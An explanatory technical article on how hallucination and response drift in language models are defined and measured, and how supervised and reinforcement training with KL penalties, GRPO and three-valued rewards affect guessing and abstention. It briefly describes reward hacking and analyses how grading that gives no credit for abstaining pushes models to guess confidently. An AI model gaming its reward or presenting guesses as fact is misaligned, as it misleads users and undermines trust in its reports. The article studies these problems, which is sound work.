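# Reward feedback and combined reinforcement and supervised training for reducing hallucination and response drift in language models

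## Hallucination, response drift and the training methods

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. No step checks whether the resulting sentence is true, so false statements read as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Another complaint is that a model's answers change when a user repeats a question, rewords it or keeps the conversation going, which is sometimes called response drift.

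Developers try to reduce hallucination and response drift by training the model further after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Some methods reward the model for true statements and penalise false ones. Others have the model imitate example answers but give less weight to unreliable examples, or to unreliable words within them. A third group combines imitation and reward. Evaluating these methods requires attention to definitions, because studies use the same term to count different things.

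### What counts as a hallucination, and how to count it

The term "hallucination" came into use for summarisation and translation, where the model works from a source text and an error is a departure from that text. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document places it in Paris. This hallucination is intrinsic because the source contradicts it. If the summary of an article on Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the hallucination is extrinsic because the article neither supports nor refutes the addition.

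When people began asking models questions without a source text, the answers had to be judged against facts about the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text whether or not they are true, from factuality errors, which are false regardless of the supplied text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document places the Games and a model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

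Bang and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or the training data. By this definition, a model whose data ended in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. Applying the test requires knowing what the training data contained, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it included Wikipedia. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes a single definition for every case, inaccurate world modelling that shows in the output, but someone still has to specify which world. If a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and the model replies that he is fictional and has none, whether the reply is a hallucination depends on whether it should be judged against the passage or reality. The choice also matters for training, because a reward for agreeing with a retrieved passage will reward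 a falsehood whenever the passage is wrong.

For short answers the hallucination rate looks simple, wrong answers divided by answers, until the model abstains, that is, says that it does not know or declines to answer. With $W$ wrong answers, $C$ correct ones and $A$ abstentions, one can report

$$\frac{W}{W+C}\quad\text{(share of attempts)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{W}{W+C+A}\quad\text{(share of all questions)}.$$

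The share of a model's attempted answers that are wrong can differ greatly from the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and used a judge model to sort the replies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was wrong in 48% of the answers it attempted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 45%. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama gave a wrong answer to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to about 43%. Llama also answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so these figures illustrate the difference between the two measures but are a poor guide to current systems. A training method that only makes a model decline more often will lower the share of all questions it answers wrongly, but may not change the share of its attempted answers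 that are wrong.

Long answers mix true and false statements, so hallucination is measured claim by claim. In Bang and colleagues' procedure, one model splits the answer into small checkable claims, a search step finds the five best-matching Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a model decides whether those passages support it. If $S$ of $N$ claims are supported, precision is $S/N$ and the hallucination rate is $1-S/N$. GPT-4o's precision averaged 71%, which gives a hallucination rate of 29%. This rate can include true claims, because a claim counts as unsupported whenever the search fails to find evidence for it.

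Precision alone also favours very short answers. The usual safeguard is to measure recall at $K$ as well, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$, such as 32, and capped at 1. With that target, an answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has precision 0.75 and recall 0.47, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.58. An answer with four safe claims, all supported, has precision 1 but recall 0.125, which gives an F1 score of 0.22.

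### Response drift has no settled meaning

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "response drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and one expert-approved reference answer. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) uses it for a response that departs from the developer's standing instructions. Neither definition involves asking a question more than once. In work on consistency, the relevant meaning is an unwanted change in the model's answer when a question is repeated, reworded or continued over several turns. This meaning covers three effects with different causes.

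Variation between repeated runs comes first of all from deliberate randomness. The model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

then draws a token at random with those odds. $T$ is the temperature. A high value flattens the odds and a low one sharpens them, and at $T=0$ the software simply takes the most probable token. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it, output at zero temperature is deterministic "at least theoretically". In practice, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), hardware rounds intermediate numbers slightly differently from run to run, a near-tie between two tokens flips, and everything after that token can change.

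Measuring run-to-run drift requires repeating the same prompt with every setting fixed. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), for example, uses 20 runs per task at zero temperature with a fixed seed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt twenty or thirty times and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At zero temperature, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for a locally run Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, it was 0.99 for both. These figures somewhat overstate the drift, because thirty identical texts would still score 0.03 and a moved comma makes a text count as distinct. A score of 0.09 means about three distinct texts in thirty. The paper is also a single-author company preprint that gives its Llama model a release date about a year too late.

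The results of testing a commercial chatbot can depend on the day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that, for every model tested, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Possible reasons include unannounced updates and new web search results. In that case the system itself may have changed between tests, which training for stability could not prevent.

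A model's answers can also vary when a question is paraphrased, even if the software is perfectly deterministic. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three benchmarks, about 20 ways each on average, and used a second model to discard rewordings that changed the correct answer. They then gave the rest to eight open models at zero temperature. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It was right under every wording for only 38.2% of the problems, and under at least one wording for 99.2%.

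The 38.2% figure sounds worse than it is because a problem drops out of the worst-case score after a single failure. With twenty rewordings, a failure rate of around 4% per rewording would be enough to produce it if failures were independent. The average share of problems that flipped from right to wrong also fell from 46% to as little as 34% when Thakur and colleagues changed the models that wrote, checked and judged the rewordings, and they did not check their judge against human judgments. Still, these changes hardly affected the ranking of models from fragile to sturdy. The effect is real, but its size depends a good deal on how it is measured.

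Different counting methods also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether temperature or prompt wording has more effect. In Nicholson's data, raising the temperature changed far more than rewording the prompt did. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, found the reverse in all eight models they compared. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for instance, had a consistency score of 82 across temperatures and 54 across paraphrases. Nicholson counted distinct strings, whereas Raj and colleagues counted distinct meanings, so that "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" agree. Sampling often changes the wording of an answer, but probably changes its substance less often. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, compare answers by their distance in a numerical representation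 of meaning, which also registers tone. This measure captures neither wording nor truth, and they state that the shifts they measure are not errors or hallucinations.

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input, so small differences can accumulate, though not necessarily without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured divergence over successive turns in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations and found that it settled at a finite level, which reminders could shift.

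Policy drift is the movement of a trained model's output distribution away from that of the model it started from. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to measure forgetting as the average divergence between the two distributions over a set of prompts. Policy drift is different from instability in a model's answers. A model with no further training has zero policy drift but may still give a different answer every time, while a model trained to reply "I don't know" to everything has drifted very far but always gives the same answer.

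### Stable and wrong, unstable and often right

Suppose two models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | Sydney 10 | Canberra 6, Sydney 2, Melbourne 2 |
| Hallucination rate, share of answers | 100% | 40% |
| Share giving the commonest answer | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |

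Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different answers picked from the ten match. In symbols, for answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{I}(y_i=y_j),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes $-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$, with $q_k$ the share of answers in group $k$. It is zero when every answer means the same. None of the three agreement measures uses the correct answer, and all three prefer Model A.

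*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) defines hallucination as instability under rewording, so only Model B would be hallucinating, provided the ten answers came from ten rewordings. The paper classes a stable wrong answer as an ordinary error caused by bias or missing knowledge. Most studies use the word to mean falsehood. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), for example, defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated, whether or not it recurs across answers.

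There is a decent argument for the narrow definition. A model that answers correctly under some wordings already has the knowledge, whereas one that is wrong under every wording probably needs new facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on two small models, using 30 paraphrases of each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, the models answered 62% of the questions they had first got wrong correctly under at least one variant. They were wrong under every variant for 36%, and for the remaining 2% they never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty at least once. The distinction also predicted which errors could be corrected. Seven uncertainty-based detection and correction methods fixed about 30% of the detected errors on questions the models sometimes answered correctly, and 4% on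 those they always got wrong.

In the rescuable group, the median share of paraphrases that got a correct answer was only 0.17 for one model and 0.13 for the other, which weakens the idea that the models know the answers and just need the right phrasing. Kim and colleagues also found that the second group fell from 36% to 4% when they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", as those errors turned into admissions of uncertainty.

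Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" for both groups of confident errors, which seems the better choice. Under the narrow definition, a model that tells every user the same falsehood is not hallucinating. Flouro and Chadwick, for example, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to name the largest planet, wording the question ten ways. Its answers varied among Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. A version compressed with their company's method answered "the sun" six times out of ten, yet by their definition it hallucinates less. They acknowledge this and warn against optimising stability alone. On their 50 factual prompts, however, compression made the model less stable, with average agreement falling from 0.44 to 0.23.

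Evidence from larger systems also shows that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Raj and colleagues found no correlation between consistency and accuracy in the models they tested, which are now old. Aledhari and colleagues gave DeepSeek a consistency score of 0.825, near the best of the ten systems they tested, but its answers deviated from the experts' references by 80.5%, which placed it at the bottom. Some of that deviation may not be error, because an answer can differ from a single reference and still be correct.

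### The training methods

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives that answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset $D$ of prompts with example answers and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the model gives the examples high probability, so training teaches the model to imitate them, including the false ones. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Loss weighting multiplies the loss on some examples or tokens by a factor, so that doubtful ones affect training less.

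Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a score $r(x,y)$, called the reward, for any answer the model might produce. Sometimes a verifier supplies it: a program or model that compares the answer with evidence or a known solution. Otherwise developers train a reward model, often on pairs in which a judge preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

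The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. If the judges preferred confident prose to accurate prose, confident prose will also score higher.

The model then generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

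The important change from SFT, shown under the $\mathbb{E}$, is that the answers $y$ now come from the model instead of a dataset. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods are still closely related, because the SFT update equals an RL update in which an exact copy of the example earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and every other answer earns nothing. An example to which the model assigns very low probability therefore carries a very large implicit reward, which is one reason to reweight the supervised loss.

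Pushing a reward as high as it will go tends to end in reward hacking, where the model finds outputs that score well in ways the designers did not want. The standard brake is a KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model that training starts from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL term penalizes moving away from the reference model. Jiang and colleagues say that the term is mainly there to stabilize training. It limits policy drift but does not directly reduce response drift. If the reference model gives erratic answers, staying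 close to it preserves them.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to carry out the RL step. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and uses the group itself as the standard:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

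$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the example of the ten answers about Australia, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. For Model B, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each "Canberra" has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong city −1.22. For Model A, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. This method therefore cannot correct a stable error from the model's own samples, but a single SFT example of the right answer can.

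Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction is the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The loss falls as the better answer's fraction grows relative to the worse answer's, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions, it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable.

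SFT usually comes first and RL follows. Mixed-policy training instead blends or interleaves supervised examples with the model's own samples. As Model A shows, one advantage is that the examples can introduce an answer that sampling never finds.

### Three quantities called variance

Papers on these methods often claim to reduce "variance", but the term may refer to different quantities. Variance in the answers is how much the model's answers differ from one another, which agreement and entropy measure. Variance in the reward scores is the spread of $r$ over the answers to a prompt. If Model A instead named ten different wrong cities, its answers would vary as much as ten answers can, but a right-or-wrong reward would score them all the same, so the reward variance would be zero. A learned reward model also adds noise by scoring equally good answers differently.

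Variance in the gradient estimate concerns the training run. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights, and since nobody can average over every possible answer, training estimates it from a sample:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction of steepest increase. Another sample would give a somewhat different $\hat g$. Doubling the number of independent answers roughly halves the variance of that estimate, and the model's answers are exactly as erratic as before. So a proof that some method lowers gradient variance says that training will run more smoothly. Whether users get steadier answers is a separate question, and some experiments train for that directly.

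### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show which behaviour an objective favours if its assumptions hold, but not how large the effect is in a real model. For example, it can show that a score which gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing. The best way to measure the size of the effect is a controlled comparison, in which researchers train copies of one starting model in different ways and test them on the same questions. If the results differ by more than the variation between repeated training runs, the difference comes from the training, though the finding may apply only to that model and that kind of question. Ablations remove one ingredient at a time, which helps locate the cause of a gain when a recipe changes the data, the reward and the loss all at once.

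All of these comparisons depend on a competently run baseline. A replication that fixes a faulty baseline can shrink or erase a published advantage, and it is worth more than another new method with a small improvement. Observations of released models, by contrast, cover full-scale systems that people use, but two releases differ in size, data and training all at once. If the newer one hallucinates more, reinforcement learning is only one possible cause.

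## What theory predicts about rewards, guessing and variance

The two main theoretical explanations for why training makes language models guess are that they imitate examples containing facts they don't know, and that they are graded in a way that gives no credit for abstaining.

### Imitating facts the model lacks

In a 2023 lecture that the news site The Decoder summarised, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training a model to imitate correct answers can teach it to make things up. He described a pretrained model as a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a procedure that reads answers out of the store. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi", a model that already has this fact learns to look it up and report it. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model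 has never seen the answer, "Solo", it has nothing to look up, so it learns to produce a plausible title.

Goldberg (2023) developed this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When a training example contains a fact the model hasn't learned, the model may simply memorise that question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with anything else. Or it may generalise and learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers has the same problem, since the two models have learned different facts. The weaker model may learn to make up answers where only the stronger model has the facts, and to say "I don't know" where it has the facts itself.

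Reinforcement learning is supposed to help because the model is scored on its own answers. Schulman thought imitation could teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but that the model needed rewards to learn when to do so. Goldberg adds an argument from learning theory that a careless teacher who shows only correct examples can leave out the ones that matter, whereas a learner who proposes answers and is told which ones are wrong will find its mistakes anyway.

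Goldberg writes that the core argument "provably holds", but it is informal and several of its premises are open to doubt. One is that fine-tuning changes behaviour but not knowledge. A reader replied under the essay that training all the weights could add the missing fact, much as pretraining does. That is a fair objection, but it only covers questions in the training set, and the argument is concerned with the others. How much damage unfamiliar facts do is an empirical question, which experiments on filtering the supervised data address. Another premise is that nobody can tell what the model knows. For short questions, developers can get a fair idea by sampling the model's answers before training and checking them, and they can then write "I don't know" into the examples where it fails.

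The model also needs some internal signal of whether it knows an answer, so that the reward can teach it to respond according to that signal. Schulman believed that models have such a signal, at least for simple questions.

In the sharpest reply, another reader disputed the premise that reinforcement learning corrects the problem, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which the supervised models hallucinated less than those trained further with human feedback. A third answered that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. InstructGPT's reward came from human preferences between answers, and Schulman warned that such a reward reflects what sounds convincing to people who often cannot check the facts. The InstructGPT result is therefore evidence against the claim that any reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, but it is weak evidence about rewards based on whether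 answers are true.

### Why pretraining already produces guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start earlier in training, with a base model that has only learned to predict text. They assume the training text contains no errors and ask whether the model will still produce some.

Divide the plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which gives errors no probability, and $\hat p$ the distribution the model learns. Now use the model as a classifier. Show it a mixture, half drawn from $p$ and half drawn evenly from $E$, and label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Call the share of mislabelled texts $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "Is it valid?". The theorem states that the model's own error rate when it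 generates text satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ give to the set of texts above the cut-off.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors above the cut-off plus the share of valid training text below it. Each error above the cut-off has a model probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the share of such errors is at most their total model probability. The share of training text below the cut-off is within $\delta$ of the total model probability of all text below it. That text consists of the remaining errors and at most $|V|$ valid texts, each with a model probability of at most $1/|E|$. The two shares therefore add up to at most $\mathrm{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$.

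If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The classifier's error rate is one half, so the bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.7%, so the bound is nearly tight in this case.

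For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items appeared only once, many more probably never appeared. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal result subtracts a correction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. The correction is 0.90 at 10,000 examples, which makes the bound nearly useless, and about 0.015 at 100 million.

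In this account, a model can also make errors that a better model would avoid, even when no facts are missing from the data. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one.

The main premise is that $\delta$ is small, which is a weak form of calibration (probabilities that match frequencies). Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the probabilities of texts above the cut-off would lower the pretraining loss, so ordinary training should remove the gap. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions support this, showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

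This premise also limits the result to base models. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it does not imitate the text distribution and so is badly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore gives no minimum hallucination rate for a model after further training.

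Another objection is that the theory defines truth too narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala, which this work builds on, a fact is whatever the document distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks. The objection applies less to the 2025 version, because $E$ can be any set of errors, including plain falsehoods, but that version still assumes the training data is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the data should only increase the model's errors, which is reasonable for a lower bound.

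### Grading that gives abstention nothing

Further training could remove these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the guesses survive because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under this grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates answers on a rubric that may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

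The mathematics here is trivial, as they say themselves, but the step from how developers test models to how they train them is doubtful. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". In the blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but says that they encourage guessing. In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms based on evaluation scores. That is plausible, but neither version measures how much hallucination results from those choices.

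The 2026 paper shows that a more accurate model can be less cautious. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. o4-mini would place higher on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, but OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a developer can evidently accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

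Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell in all four models, and so did accuracy. Accuracy was almost certain to fall, because the procedure can replace an answer with an abstention but not with a better answer. The result still illustrates the point about incentives, since a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. The remedy would also miss errors that a model repeats.

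When reinforcement learning uses a right-or-wrong reward, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a false answer. Suppose a model samples eight answers to one question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. Under GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65, and the wrong answers and abstentions each have −0.38. This shows a gap in the case for reinforcement learning as a cure for hallucination. Goldberg correctly expected made-up answers to score badly in the long run, but under this reward honest abstentions score just as badly.

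### The answering threshold

The remedy is to change the payoffs. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $-c$, and let $q$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns $q-c(1-q)$ on average. That exceeds $a$ when

$$q>\frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

Ordinary accuracy sets $a=0$ and $c=0$, so the threshold is 0 and the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With $a=0$ and $c=1$, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With $a=1$ and $c=0$, the threshold is 1. Abstaining then earns as much as a correct answer, so the reward never favours answering, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on every question.

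Different reward schemes can have the same threshold. Giving 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for errors has a threshold of 0.75, and so does giving nothing for abstaining and deducting 3 for an error. (The 2025 preprint lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) The second scheme is the first multiplied by four, minus 3. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, so its advantages are identical for both. In methods that use the raw reward, the same KL penalty is four times weaker relative to the reward under the second scheme.

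The formula also makes precise Schulman's complaint that a reward model trained on rankings learns which of two answers is better but gets no effective signal of how much better. Suppose every judge ranks a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, which is all that OpenAI specifies for its models, according to Kalai and colleagues. Any threshold for answering between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so the ranking alone cannot teach a model when to answer.

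Kalai and colleagues propose stating the payoffs in the question, for example that a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model could then guess in a quiz but abstain when asked for a lift's capacity limit, where the penalty for a mistake is much larger. If the penalty is unstated, either a model that guesses often or one that abstains often can score higher, depending on which penalty the examiner had in mind.

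The calculation assumes that the model has some internal information about $q$. If nothing inside the model distinguishes questions it gets right 90% of the time from those it gets right 10% of the time, its best policy is to answer all of them or none. Experiments with three-valued rewards test how closely real models match the calculation.

### What the KL penalty does to the answers

The threshold tells a perfectly free policy what to do. With the KL penalty, training instead maximises the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ for each prompt. To find the best policy, define

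$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1.

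Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, wrongly 70% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. Right answers and abstentions earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and $e^{1/\beta}=10$. The weights are $0.25\times10=2.5$ for right, $0.70$ for wrong and $0.05\times10=0.5$ for abstaining, which add up to 3.7. Dividing by 3.7 gives about 68% right, 19% wrong and 14% abstaining. Because right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the KL penalty keeps their ratio at the reference model's five to one, so the model keeps answering.

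The formula only multiplies the reference probabilities. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million rises to about one in 100,000 before rescaling, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the penalty as penalizing a model for putting probability where the reference would not. Dropping answers adds much less to the penalty. A policy that dropped the wrong answers, which hold 70% of the probability, and kept the rest in proportion would have a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.3)$, about 1.2.

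When this model answers, it is right 26% of the time, so by the threshold it should abstain if an error loses 1 point. The KL optimum instead has it answer correctly 95% of the time, because that optimum is computed for a training prompt, where the grader has revealed which answer is right. The model can learn to reply "Canberra" to that one question. On a new question, it has had no such feedback on its candidate answers, and it may have learned only how readily to answer.

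Suppose, as an extreme case, that training can change only the balance between answering and abstaining on new questions, and that answers stay right 26% of the time. The same formula then applies with two options, abstaining and answering, where answering earns its average reward. The same reference model and $\beta$ give the following results.

| Reward for right / abstaining / wrong | Training prompt: right / wrong / abstains | New question: right / wrong / abstains |
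|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% / 70% / 5% | 25% / 70% / 5% |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 77% / 22% / 2% | 26% / 72% / 3% |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 68% / 19% / 14% | 20% / 57% / 22% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 95% / 3% / 2% | 23% / 64% / 14% |

On the training prompt every reward looks like a cure. On new questions the right-or-wrong reward makes the model guess slightly more than before, and the other two reduce wrong answers only by increasing abstentions. The share of attempted answers that are wrong stays at 74% throughout. (The last row looks especially good on the training prompt partly because its rewards span two points, which makes the KL penalty weaker by comparison.)

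Real training probably falls somewhere between the two columns. A model may learn a habit that carries over to new questions, such as checking a sum or recalling a related fact before answering, and then more of its attempts at them will be right. But the formula does not guarantee this. Reward can rise on the training prompts without the model gaining any knowledge elsewhere, so only tests on unseen questions can show whether a method made the model more accurate or just less willing to answer.

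### When right answers are rare

Training can reach the optimum only through the answers it samples. Suppose a model gets a question right 5% of the time and GRPO draws eight answers. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.95^8$, or 66%. At a 1% success rate, it is 92%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a group with no right answers affects training only through the KL penalty, as with Model A's ten "Sydney" answers. At the 5% rate, it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer. Easy questions waste samples too, because at a 95% success rate, 66% of groups contain only right answers and also affect training only through the KL penalty.

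Giving abstentions a higher reward than errors leaves fewer groups without a signal. Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, wrong 90% and abstains 5%. Now only the groups in which all eight answers are wrong, about 43% of them, lack a signal. But another 23% contain an abstention and no right answer, so the model can only learn from them to abstain more. On hard questions, it may therefore learn to decline before it has come across enough right answers to learn anything else. Conversely, Goldberg notes that a model that never says "I don't know" can never earn a reward for saying it, and he suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining.

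Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rare rewards cause hallucination. They derive that for a success rate $p$, the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and conclude that it is extremely high when $p$ is small. This is backwards, because $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as $p$ does. The variance relative to the square of the average gradient does grow. It is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at a 50% success rate and 19 at 5%. When rewards are rare, most samples contribute nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a large jump. Rare rewards are therefore still a practical concern because they make training noisy, but this doesn't establish that they cause false answers.

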